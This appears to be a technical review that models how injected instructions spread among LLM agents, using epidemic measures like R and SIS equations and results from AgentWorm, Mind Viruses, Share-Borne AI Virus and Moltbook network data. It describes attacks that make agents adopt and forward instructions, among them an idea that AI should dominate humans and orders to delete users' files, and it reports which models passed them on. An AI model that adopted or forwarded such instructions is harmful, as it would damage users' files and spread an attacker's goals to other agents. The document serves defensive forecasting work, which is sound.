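*Mind Viruses* tested text that persuades agents to adopt an idea and spread it. In the first of two set-ups, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers planted the text in one agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first) and let that agent do nothing except send messages. At the end, a language model scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it promoted the idea, and only a 3 counted as infection.

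The two harmless ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, generally spread in all the models tested. DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception on AI welfare because its agents did not write to their memory files. The researchers attribute this to a lack of ability, so the score is weak evidence of resistance. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

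In these teams, the planted agent could write to all five others. When the researchers let it write to only one agent, which could write to the rest, few agents adopted the idea, mainly because it failed to spread from that second agent to the others. The planted agent had a system prompt designed to spread the idea and no other task, whereas the second agent had only read some messages and had its own coding work. The share infected in the fully connected team therefore mostly measures how well the planted agent persuades others, while R depends on the agents infected after it. A forecaster could treat the planted agent as a separate type in the next-generation matrix.

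### Chains of brief meetings

The second set-up measured later hops directly. An infected agent met one clean agent, and each had ten turns to act and exchange messages. The researchers then wiped both contexts. If the second agent's files contained the instruction, that agent then met another clean one.

If every infected agent met 20 others and infected half of them, one infected agent would lead to 10 new infections in the first hop and 1,000 in the third. To keep the experiment manageable, the researchers fixed the number of meetings per hop and divided them evenly among the agents infected in the previous hop. The share of meetings that cause an infection estimates the transmission probability p for that hop, and the instruction can keep spreading if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. If only one or two agents become infected in a hop, all later infections come from them,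 so an unusual copy of the instruction can affect the results of every later hop, and the published error bars don't include this source of variation.

Most of these tests used four instructions that called for actions ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting the user's files. The table shows how the meetings ended. The identity file describes an agent's character and goals, and the framework adds it to the system prompt in every session.

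| Infected agent | Receiver infected | Agent did not pass it on | Receiver did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, instruction in identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, instruction in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Among the later agents, 88% had the instruction in the identity file, which gives an average success rate of about 50%. The rate fell from 61% because later agents often failed to pass the instruction on, especially when it was in a file they did not read automatically. In the previous section's breakdown, this is a low retransmission probability rather than verification. Receivers did not become more careful. When a later agent with the instruction in its identity file passed it on, receivers adopted it 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the first agent.

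Giving agents a coding task had a similar effect. Infected agents found leftover project files and resumed the project without passing the instruction on. Agents with an empty identity file became infected more often than those with the default one. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious and lowered the rate considerably.

The models' susceptibility did not track their capability. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the four action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed them on. Even the first Sonnet agent, which had the instruction in its identity file, refused to follow it, deleted it and warned the other agent.

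### Why rewritten text decays

*AgentWorm* also followed 90 chains of up to five hops, 30 for each route. The success rate per further hop was 0.96 with the add-on, 0.86 with the web page and 0.74 with the direct message. If these rates stayed constant, 82%, 47% and 22% of chains would still be spreading after five hops.

With the add-on and the web page, every receiver reads the same stored file. An infected agent only has to pass on a pointer to it, so the tenth receiver would get the same text as the first. For a direct message, the model has to generate the text again, influenced by everything else in its context. It may shorten a sentence, soften an order or leave out a step. The next agent starts from the altered version, so the changes accumulate, and the chain ends once the instruction to copy is too vague to follow. In *AgentWorm*, orders from a coordinator turned into suggestions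 from a colleague.

The decay seems to speed up along the chain. The 30 direct-message chains had a mean length of 3.0, so about 90 hops succeeded in total. A success rate of 0.74 per hop implies roughly 30 failures, or nearly one per chain, so hardly any chains can have completed the fifth hop. A single-hop test would be badly misleading on this route, because Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model, forwarded the instruction in 99% of single-hop trials.

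Text can also keep spreading after it loses its original meaning. In some chains in *Mind Viruses*, the infection rate held steady over ten hops while agents' support for the original idea faded. A claim about American dominance ended up as a remark about the software the agents ran on. Agents retold the idea in their own words and mixed it with the default text of their identity files. Instructions that asked for exact copying, including the four action instructions, changed much less and kept a roughly constant infection rate after a small drop at the second hop.

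Copying errors occasionally made an instruction more infectious. In runs of 20 hops, the researchers wiped every file except the identity file, and all four action instructions survived. Two stayed almost unchanged, while the other two accumulated changes. When the researchers tested the altered versions on new agents, some infected more agents than the original had. A transmission probability measured on the first hop may therefore be too low for a long outbreak, although the setting was artificial.

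*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested newer models in simulated offices where assistants share files. Infected assistants included the attacker's goal in 69% of the files they wrote and the exact instruction in 55%, and the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 were about half as high. In the main experiments, infected assistants sent their files to an outside service that restored the full injected text, which avoided much of this loss in copying. With the service, the chance that a chain of infections continued for another hop was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

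These estimates account for chains that were still active when the simulation ended, which happened in 65 of the 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Continuation is the number of further hops divided by the sum of further hops and chains that stopped before the simulation ended. A chain that has reached hop four and is still active at the end counts as three successes and no failures.

A chain continues if at least one reader becomes infected, so the continuation rate can be much higher than the probability of transmission to each reader. For example, if five assistants read an infected assistant's files and each has an independent 22% chance of infection, the continuation rate is 71%.

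### Do agents forward without verifying?

No single value of V, the share of exposures that readers reject, fits all models. Assuming no verification sets V to 0, which is close to correct for Minimax-M2.5. It failed to forward the instruction in only 5% of the *AgentWorm* trials. Kimi-K2.5 failed in 45%, so its V could be as high as 0.45, although some of those failures may not have been refusals. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, V was practically 1 in the chains of *Mind Viruses*.

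V also depends on how the request arrives. Wu and colleagues compared direct requests for a prohibited action with inherited work that was about to perform the same action:

| Model | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10% | 40% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the model took the action. Each model attempted each of the 20 tasks only once per condition, so the exact values are uncertain, but the rate rose for every model. A refusal rate measured with direct requests would therefore overestimate how often these models reject what other agents send them.

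Some agents do check messages consistently when they have something to check them against. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, Grok 4.3 followed its rule of believing the more reliable source in all 420 decisions, and answered that it was unsure when both sources had the same rating. This check relies on the label, so an infected agent that could attach a high rating to its messages would pass every time.

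Agents that refuse at first may give in later. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) tracked what agents privately believed during group discussions that included attackers. After the first round, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest share of agents that had privately given in, at 23%, so an estimate of V from that round alone would have ranked it as the safest of the six models. By the end, its share was the highest, at 76%. The other models' shares rose sooner and then levelled off, the lowest at 31%.

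Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly all infection in *Mind Viruses* but became easier to infect when its identity file was empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused with an empty file, even after the researchers evolved new versions of the text against Sonnet. Their method mostly produced text that openly asks to be copied, so it did not test the model's response to subtler text. The warning that nearly stopped the spread suggests that verification depends on an agent's instructions as well as its model.

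### Biases in the published rates

Most of these rates describe attacks tuned to particular models. *Mind Viruses* evolved its text on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so low rates for other models may partly mean that the text did not suit them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned its attack to each model separately, then tested it on new goals and offices. The search took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. For Grok 4.6, the researchers stopped after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, about 20% of chains reached a second hop, and GPT-5.6 Luna had been about as resistant at a similar stage. A low rate may therefore reflect the attacker's budget, and the rate for a tuned attack probably overestimates the rate for text that nobody has optimised.

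An *AgentWorm* trial can include 24 turns of conversation, so its success rate can cover many contacts. Suppose a trial with Kimi-K2.5 used all 24 turns and each turn had the same independent chance of infecting the receiver. A success rate of 40% per trial would then be only about 2% per turn, and multiplying the 40% by the number of messages an agent sends would overestimate R many times over. A forecaster can avoid this by multiplying the success rate per encounter by the number of encounters. With five encounters per cycle, R per cycle is 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 if infected agents can try three times and 1.1 if they can try only once.

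Counting agents that adopt the instruction but don't pass it on also inflates R. The forwarding test in *AgentWorm* is stricter than a test of adoption, but it only checks that the instruction appears in the agent's next reply, so a weakened copy could pass. The five-hop chains are a better guide because every copy has to infect another agent, but there were only ten chains for each combination of route and command.

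The test channels were also unusually quiet. In *AgentWorm*, the agents had little to read apart from the infected agent's messages, and no people were present to notice a strange request, so the researchers expect slower spread and lower success per hop in real channels. *Mind Viruses* tested this with a simulated social network full of unrelated posts. After an extensive search, its researchers found text that could infect the first reader but none that then infected a second, because the first reader's own posts mixed the instruction with other things it had read. They did better only when a program, rather than the model, copied the text into the reader's files. The infected agent's post then infected a new reader about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4.

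## Measuring who passes content to whom

Calculating R requires the contact rates between agents as well as transmission probabilities. Operators can reconstruct many of the contact rates from logs, but logs rarely include every read, and the missing reads can distort a forecast as badly as a wrong transmission probability.

### Building a network from logs

The basic log entry describes a read and gives the reader, the writer, the item and the time. For messages, the log has to show when the recipient's agent opened the message, which can be hours after it was sent. For files, the operator has to match each read to every agent whose text was in the file at that moment, since the last agent to edit the file may have left older text in place. For a memory, the log has to list the records that each search returned.

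The operator draws a link from writer to reader, the direction an instruction would travel, and weights it by the number of reads per hour. The entry for that pair in the next-generation matrix is this weight multiplied by the transmission probability and the average infectious period.

These totals leave out the order of the reads. Suppose the log for four agents contains three lines:

| Time | Reader | Writer |
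|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | D | C |
| 10:00 | C | B |
| 11:00 | B | A |

A map of which agents read which can overstate how far an instruction spreads if it leaves out the times of the reads. In one example, B reads A, C reads B, D reads C, and an instruction is planted in A at 8:00. The map shows a route from A to all three other agents, but the instruction reaches only B that day, even if every read infects the reader, because C read B's output an hour before B became infected. If the agents repeat this schedule every day, C becomes infected on the second day and D on the third, 46 hours after B. If the reads happened in the opposite order, D would become infected two hours after B. If every agent's context clears overnight, the instruction never gets past B.

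A long observation period can also inflate the number of peers. If two new colleagues read an agent's output each working day, a month's log will show about 40 readers. But if the agent's context clears every evening, it can infect only the two who read its output that day. At a transmission probability of 0.1, R is 0.2, but using the monthly count would give 4. The operator should count readers over one infectious period.

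### Common structures

The table gives the spectral radius for ten agents, assuming each link carries one exposure per infectious period. R is the spectral radius multiplied by the transmission probability.

| Structure | Spectral radius | Hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, one way | 0 | None |
| Chain, both ways | 1.9 | None |
| Orchestrator with nine workers, both ways | 3 | The orchestrator |
| Random gossip, three exposures per agent | 3 | None |
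| Group chat | 9 | None, as all agents are equal |
| Shared repository where everyone reads every item | 9 | None among agents, but any file can infect all of them |

At a transmission probability of 0.3, R is 0.9 for the orchestrator and its workers and 2.7 for the group chat.

The spectral radius of the one-way chain is zero because it measures growth over many generations, and a ten-agent chain with no way back ends after nine hops. But if each hop succeeds with probability 0.9, an instruction planted in the first agent still infects 5.5 of the other nine on average. For one-way pipelines, forecasters should therefore multiply the probabilities along the route and ignore R.

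A social feed has no standard value, because a ranking algorithm decides which posts each agent reads. Experiments don't provide one either, since they mostly use small, regular networks. For example, *AgentSafe* (2025) tested a defence on chains, cycles, binary trees and complete graphs of 4 to 10 agents.

### Moltbook

The largest public record of contacts between agents comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site launched in January 2026 where AI agents post and comment. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) links each commenter to the author of the post or comment they answered, and weights each link by the number of replies. By 2 February, the network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 links. A forecaster tracing an infection has to reverse the direction of these links, because content passes from the author to the commenter who read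 it.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first three and a half days. The median agent received replies from six others but replied to only one. A few accounts replied to very large numbers of agents, which raised both averages to 11.7. Two agents in the main part of the network were 2.9 links apart on average, but this distance counts links in either direction, so an instruction could not follow many of these short routes.

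In a directed network, a hub amplifies spread only if it both reads many agents and has many readers. An agent's contribution is the number of agents it reads multiplied by the number that read it, divided by the total number of links in the network. If links are otherwise random, these contributions add up to approximately the spectral radius. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found no overlap in the network's first twelve days between the top 20 accounts for commenting on others and the top 20 for attracting comments. That separation should slow an instruction down. But one account received comments from 423 agents and commented on 401. With about 109,000 links in the network, this account adds 1.6 to the estimate. Another account, with 288 commenters, had commented on only 12 agents and adds 0.03.

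Estimates of reciprocity, the share of links that run both ways, differ widely. Holtz found 19.7%, and Price and colleagues found about 1%. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found 3.3% over 40 days, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Price and colleagues could see only comments made directly on posts, so an author's reply to a commenter in the same thread didn't count. All three figures also miss authors who read the comments on their posts without answering.

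Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, extended the record to the end of July, with 17.7 million comments. They compared commenting patterns within groups of three accounts with those on early Reddit. Moltbook had more cases of one account commenting on two others that did not interact with each other. It had fewer chains in which a second account commented on the first and a third on the second, the pattern that would carry an instruction onward.

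The biggest hub on Moltbook may be an instruction file on the site's server rather than an agent. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents that install the site's add-on for OpenClaw fetch this file every 30 minutes by default and follow its steps. When the site redesigned the file in March, the daily number of posts halved. Networks built from comments leave the file out, although it could reach every agent on the default schedule within half an hour.

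They also contain links that can mislead. Among the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of the 40 days, a quarter of the intervals between actions were shorter than a second. This suggests that scripts were posting in bulk, so some comments were probably made without a language model reading the post. Accounts also came and went quickly. Of those with at least five actions, 92.7% took none in the last two days. Price and colleagues' full network has 14,067 accounts, but a typical day had 1,742 before 4 February and 3,725 from then on. A post can still infect readers after its author has gone, but the timing of first comments suggests that it usually doesn't do so for long, since 81% of them arrived within five minutes and 7.5% after more than a day.

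In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) treated the author and commenters of each thread as a group, using one-hour windows. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly agents took part. The coefficient is 0 if all agents are in the same number of groups and approaches 1 if a few agents account for nearly all participation. It stayed above 0.59 in every week from January to March. It was still high after they removed suspected puppet accounts, although the paper gives its value as both 0.78 and 0.86.

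Lu and colleagues conclude that hubs prevent shared behaviour from taking hold on Moltbook, but their argument concerns behaviour that agents adopt only when several others in a group already have it. In their simulations of 100 agents, a convention that started with 5% of agents reached 91% when one adopter was enough to pass it on, but under 2% when most of a group of three had to hold it. An injected instruction can succeed in a single contact, and in their equations uneven connections speed up single-contact spread.

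### Cascades in working teams

Moltbook agents mostly talk, whereas the agents in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. They worked in teams of 8 to 512 under seven communication structures. Venkatesh and Cui recorded over 1.5 million interactions and traced each intermediate result back to the one it grew out of. A cascade consists of all the steps that descend from one starting result.

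The chance of a cascade of size x was roughly proportional to x^(−α)·e^(−x/x_c), a power law with a cut-off near x_c. The exponent α was 2.22 for all kinds of steps combined, and ranged from 2.16 for bursts of contradiction to 2.71 for merging results. At 2.22, cascades of at least 100 steps are only 2.3 times as common as those of at least 200, if both sizes are well below the cut-off. The largest cascade had 1,320 steps. An operator who samples a few dozen cascades will probably miss the ones that connect the most agents.

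Denser structures allowed longer cascades. When agents delegated coding tasks, the cut-off was 22 steps in a chain, 29 in a star and 37 in a mesh. Doubling the number of agents made the largest cascade about 80% bigger. In the biggest teams, the busiest tenth of active agents did about a third of the work.

None of this involved an attack, and the sizes count steps rather than agents, so they don't measure how many agents an instruction would reach. They show how far it could travel if it stayed attached to the work. Venkatesh and Cui suggest that the teams operate near the point where each result leads to one more on average, which would correspond to R = 1. The exponents are weak evidence for this, because a simple branching process at its threshold has an exponent of 1.5. Their finding that active results attract still more activity is more useful for forecasting. An infected result that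 many agents are already discussing would then gain readers faster than a constant contact rate predicts.

### Position in the network

*NetSafe* (2024), an early study of network structure and agent safety, found that attacks spread more easily in highly connected networks. Later results depend more on the model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), the star was the riskiest structure for Qwen3-VL, with a harm rate of 37%, compared with 20% to 21% for the chain and mesh. For Llama 70B, the mesh was the riskiest, at 36%. GPT-5.4 did not exceed 3% with any structure.

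Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, tested the effect of network position in much larger populations. Their agents met in pairs, and each pair tried to choose the same word from two options. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated up to 100,000 agents using answer probabilities that earlier work had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

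Each attack run started with 10,000 agents that all used one word. Some were then replaced with committed agents that always used the other word. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table shows its median across models and word pairs for two networks, one with pronounced hubs and one where most agents had four or five links.

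| Position of committed agents | Network with hubs | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker on the first network would need about 260 agents if it chose hubs or 1,600 if it chose at random. Hubs have this advantage largely because they are more active. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had 55 links on average and the least-connected half had 4.4, so a hub took part in over 12 times as many meetings as an agent in the least-connected half.

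These percentages are not thresholds for an injected instruction, because an agent in this game changes its word after repeated meetings and the committed agents never recover. The ranking of positions should still apply wherever agents with more links also have more contacts. The effect of the network as a whole is harder to transfer, because it went in opposite directions for the two models. With randomly placed attackers, overturning the word that Phi-4 agents preferred took 29% of the population when everyone could meet everyone, but 13% when each agent had four fixed partners. For Llama agents, the share rose from 24% to 31%.

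Passaro and colleagues also reshuffled all the links before every meeting but kept each agent's number of links the same. Agreement usually came sooner, by 14% at the median and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. A forecaster who knows how many partners each agent has, but not which ones, makes the same simplification and will probably overestimate how fast an instruction spreads.

### Missing contacts and the error in R

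Operators usually have better records of what agents write than of what they read. They may know that an agent searched a memory but not which results entered its context, and they rarely see what happens once a message reaches another company's agents. Moltbook's public data also cover writing better than reading. Lu and colleagues count 1.6 million registered agents, of which only 174,458 ever posted or commented. The rest may read posts without the data showing it. A silent reader that adopts an instruction adds to the number of adopters but not to R, unless it passes the instruction on elsewhere, such as in its user's email.

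When there is no record of which agents read which posts, researchers sometimes infer it from shared wording. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) links Moltbook posts that share a phrase of two to five words and treats the earliest post as the source. Two agents can easily produce the same short phrase independently, especially if they run on the same model. Longer matches are not conclusive either. Holtz found that 34% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16% of all messages. A single operator with many accounts could produce this repetition without any agent reading another's messages.

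If each link carries its own traffic and agents have similar numbers of peers, R is proportional to the number of peers per agent. Suppose an infected agent has a 15% chance of infecting each peer. An operator who guesses that each agent has five peers gets an R of 0.75 and expects an average outbreak of four agents. If the true number is eight, R is 1.2, and a large outbreak would reach 31% of the population.

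In a network with hubs, using the average number of links per agent underestimates R, even when the average is right. In Passaro and colleagues' network with hubs, agents had between 4 and 100 links and 8.6 on average. R depends on the ratio ⟨d²⟩/⟨d⟩, which is about 19 for that distribution, so an R based on the average would be less than half the true value. If each agent divides a fixed number of messages among its peers, the operator should count messages instead of links.

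Random gaps in the logs are fairly easy to correct. If the logs contain a random 60% of all reads, every entry in the matrix is too low by the same factor, and dividing R by 0.6 corrects the estimate. This does not work for Price and colleagues' data, because they could collect at most 100 comments per post. The missing links all belong to the most popular posts, so the network understates the influence of the accounts that could infect the most readers.

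## Calculating a forecast

A forecaster who has contact rates, transmission probabilities and a recovery rate can calculate the forecast in a few lines of arithmetic. Finding out which inputs the result depends on is harder, especially when some of them are guesses.

### From single trials to 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* uses the SIS model to project how its attack would spread among 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw instances in April 2026. In each cycle, an infected agent interacts with five peers and infects each one with a probability equal to the success rate in the trials, which ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The projection assumes that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle.

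The SIS equations run in continuous time, so the figures per cycle have to become rates. Take Kimi-K2.5. While nearly all agents are clean, an infected agent infects 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per cycle, which turns one infected agent into three. Something that grows at a constant rate β multiplies by e^β in each cycle, so

β = ln(1 + 5 × 0.40) = ln 3 = 1.099.

Clean-up leaves 95% of infected agents still infected after a cycle, which gives a recovery rate of

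γ = −ln(1 − 0.05) = 0.051.

The infection settles where new infections balance clean-ups, at a share of

1 − γ/β = 1 − 0.051/1.099 = 0.953.

About 38,100 of the 40,000 agents would then be infected at any time. The table shows the same calculation for the other models and for operators who clean half of the infected agents per cycle, which raises γ to −ln 0.5 = 0.693.

| Model | Success rate | β | Infected share, 5% cleaned | Infected share, 50% cleaned |
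|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 1.649 | 97% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 1.589 | 97% | 56% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 1.335 | 96% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 1.099 | 95% | 37% |

These values match the published ranges of 95% to 97% and 37% to 58%. In *AgentWorm*'s one-peer scenario, the average success rate is 63%, so β is ln 1.63 = 0.489. If operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle, the instruction dies out because β is below the cleaning rate of 0.693. If they clean only 5%, the infection settles at 90% of agents.

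The same equations give the speed. If a share i₀ of agents is infected at the start and i* is the share at which the infection settles, the infected share after t cycles is

i(t) = i* / (1 + (i*/i₀ − 1)·e^(−(β−γ)t)).

For Minimax-M2.5, *AgentWorm* gives about five cycles to near-total saturation in one passage and seven to eight in another. For a population of 40,000 with one agent infected at the start, the formula gives 7% infected after five cycles and 87% after eight, so only the longer estimate fits.

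### Infections per cycle and per lifetime

The R₀ values in *AgentWorm*, from 2.0 to 4.2, are infections per cycle, whereas Wu and colleagues count infections over the whole lifetime of an infected session. In the continuous version of the model, the lifetime figure is β/γ, which is 21 for Kimi-K2.5 and 32 for Minimax-M2.5. *AgentWorm* treats any R₀ above 1 as a guarantee of a self-sustaining outbreak.

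The number of others an infected agent infects per cycle and the growth factor of the infected population can fall on opposite sides of 1. With one peer and a success rate of 63%, an infected agent infects 0.63 others per cycle, yet the instruction settles at 90% of the population when operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. With two peers, an infected agent infects 1.26 others per cycle, but if operators clean 70% of infected agents per cycle, the number of infected agents is multiplied by 2.26 × 0.3 = 0.68 each cycle and the instruction dies out.

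*AgentWorm* calculates its percentages from β and γ, so the label does not affect them. But a reader who put the published R₀ into the standard formula would get the wrong infected share. For Kimi-K2.5, 1 − 1/2.0 gives 50% instead of 95%.

### Which assumptions matter

Only the success rates in this projection come from measurements. The number of peers and the cleaning rate are assumptions, and a cycle has no fixed length. At a cleaning rate of 5% per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, which is 20 hours if a cycle takes an hour and 20 days if it takes a day.

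The projection also assumes that an infected agent's peers are a new random sample of the whole population in every cycle, and it applies the success rate after repeated attempts to each peer. A trial can take up to 24 turns of conversation, so an infected agent might need 120 turns per cycle to reach that rate with five peers.

The table starts from the published case for Kimi-K2.5 and changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how long the instruction takes to spread from one infected agent to 10,000.

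| Assumption changed | β/γ | Infected share in the long run | Cycles to 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 95% | 9 |
| Success after one attempt only (22%) | 14.5 | 93% | 14 |
| One peer per cycle instead of five | 6.6 | 85% | 34 |
| Operators clean 50% per cycle instead of 5% | 1.6 | 37% | 26 |
| 40% of agents always adopt, 60% never do | 21.4 | 38% | 10 |
| Agents form closed groups of six | Not applicable | At most 0.015% | Never |

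The success rate and the number of peers hardly affect the long-run infected share, because the published case is so far above the threshold. The uninfected share is γ/β, the inverse of the second column. When β/γ is 21, about 5% of agents are uninfected at any time, and reducing β/γ by a third adds only two percentage points. The number of peers has a much larger effect on how fast the instruction spreads. With one peer per cycle, operators would have almost four times as long to notice the outbreak.

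The row on permanent refusal uses the same trial result as the published case. A success rate of 40% could mean that every agent gives in to 40% of approaches, or that 40% of agents always give in and the rest never do. *AgentWorm* assumes the first, so an agent that has just refused three attempts faces the same risk in the next cycle. Once the infection is near its long-run level, a clean agent stays clean for only about one cycle on average. If refusals are permanent instead, perhaps because the agent keeps a note of them, the infection can never reach more than 40% of agents. The trials can't show which assumption is more accurate over many cycles, because the researchers reset the agents before each trial. The small gain from repeated attempts with GLM-5 suggests that at least some refusals last.

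The assumption of uniform mixing affects the forecast most. Suppose the 40,000 agents belong to closed groups of six, such as small firms whose agents write only to each other. Each agent still has five peers, and the success and cleaning rates stay the same, but an instruction that starts in one agent can infect at most six. Real populations lie somewhere between these closed groups and complete mixing, and a forecaster can't tell where from the average number of peers, which is five in both cases.

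Changing one assumption at a time can also hide interactions between them. Using the success rate after one attempt lowers the infected share from 95% to 93% when operators clean 5% per cycle, but from 37% to 7% when they clean 50%. In the second case, the lower success rate puts β/γ at 1.07, just above the threshold. Across all five models, the published range of 37% to 58% becomes 7% to 51%. A forecaster should therefore repeat the analysis from a starting point near the threshold, where small input errors change the forecast most.

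In *AgentWorm*'s equations, the instruction dies out once γ exceeds β, which happens when operators clean more than 67% of infected agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5, or 81% for Minimax-M2.5. The equations therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that more frequent cleaning cannot prevent large-scale compromise on its own. Whether operators could clean agents that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts.

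### Steps or continuous time

The conversion to continuous rates is an assumption, and it matters when many agents change state within a cycle. *The limitations of discrete-time approaches to continuous-time contagion dynamics* (Fennell, Melnik and Gleeson, 2016) compares continuous-time SIS models with versions that advance in fixed steps. Converting a rate directly into a probability per step causes an error of less than 0.01 when that probability is below 0.1, but about 0.1 when it is 0.5. Updating all nodes at once adds more error, because in continuous time each new infection immediately changes the risk for others. Large steps can also shift the epidemic threshold.

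Fennell and colleagues treat continuous time as the true process and steps as the approximation. For agents, the reverse may be true, for example if operators run a clean-up once a day. If operators clean half of the infected agents per cycle but miss those infected during the current cycle, the long-run infected share for Kimi-K2.5 is 58% in steps and 37% in continuous time. With one peer and a success rate of 63%, the instruction settles at 16% in steps but dies out in continuous time. At 5% cleaning, the two methods nearly agree, with shares for Kimi-K2.5 of 94% in steps and 95% in continuous time.

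### The chance that nothing happens

*AgentWorm*'s curves show what happens once an outbreak is under way. They are smooth averages, so they leave out the possibility that the first infected agent is cleaned before it infects anyone. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, give the standard estimate for SIS and SIR models. If R is above 1 and n individuals are infected at the start, the chance that the infection dies out early is

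(1/R)^n.

If R is β/γ and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, a single infected agent has a 3% to 5% chance of not starting an outbreak. If they clean half, the chance is 42% for Minimax-M2.5 and 63% for Kimi-K2.5. The projected share of 37% for Kimi-K2.5 is therefore the level an outbreak would reach if it started, but a single introduction would most likely infect almost no other agents. If the instruction enters through ten agents instead, the chance of no outbreak falls to 1%.

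This estimate accounts only for differences in how long infections last. When agents also differ in how many others read their output, the forecaster needs a distribution based on observed infections.

### One infected assistant in a file-sharing network

*Share-Borne AI Virus* provides such a distribution, from 12 simulated runs in which 30 personal assistants exchanged files. The 103 assistants infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect an average of 1.66 others each, and the dispersion parameter k was 0.79. Suppose one assistant becomes infected in a much larger population with the same pattern of spread.

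If the number of assistants that each one infects followed a Poisson distribution, the extinction probability q would solve

q = e^(−1.66(1−q)).

With the measured dispersion, the negative binomial equation applies instead:

q = (1 + (1.66/0.79)(1 − q))^(−0.79).

Repeated substitution solves both equations. Setting q to 0 on the right side of the second equation gives 3.10^(−0.79) = 0.41, the chance that the first assistant infects nobody. Putting 0.41 back in gives (1 + 2.10 × 0.59)^(−0.79) = 0.53, the chance that the chain has ended by the second generation, and each further substitution adds a generation.

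| Chain has ended by | Poisson | Measured dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 19% | 41% |
| Generation 2 | 26% | 53% |
| Generation 3 | 29% | 58% |
| Generation 5 | 32% | 62% |
| Any generation | 33% | 64% |

With the same average, an outbreak is therefore likely if infections follow a Poisson distribution but unlikely with the measured dispersion. Most chains that die out do so early, so the forecast changes quickly. A chain that is still spreading after five generations has about a 5% chance of dying out. The median time from an infection to those it caused was ten time steps, so an operator would have to wait about 50 steps to reach that point.

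The four models differed enough to change their order of risk:

| Model | R | Dispersion k | Chance of dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | Over 1,000 | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 1.18 | 61% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.62 | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest R, but an outbreak among Luna assistants was also the least likely to die out, because no Luna assistant infected more than three others and the infections were spread evenly. Such an outbreak would be smaller, however. If assistants cannot be reinfected, the final-size equation predicts that an outbreak would reach 44% of them at R = 1.32 and 83% at R = 2.12.

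### How uncertain the inputs are

An estimate of R averaged over 103 assistants has a wide margin of error, particularly when a few of them cause most of the infections. With k at 0.79, the variance is 1.66 + 1.66²/0.79 = 5.15, so the standard error of R is √(5.15/103) = 0.22. The 95% interval for R runs from about 1.2 to 2.1, and the chance that the instruction dies out falls from 84% at the low end to 52% at the high end. The interval for R is probably still too narrow, because assistants in the same run shared a schedule and a set of files.

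One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others. Without it, the average over all models would be 1.49 and the chance of dying out 71%, if the dispersion stayed the same. This shows how much the forecast depends on whether a short experiment happens to include such a case. The assistant still belongs in the data because the dispersion parameter describes rare cases like this one.

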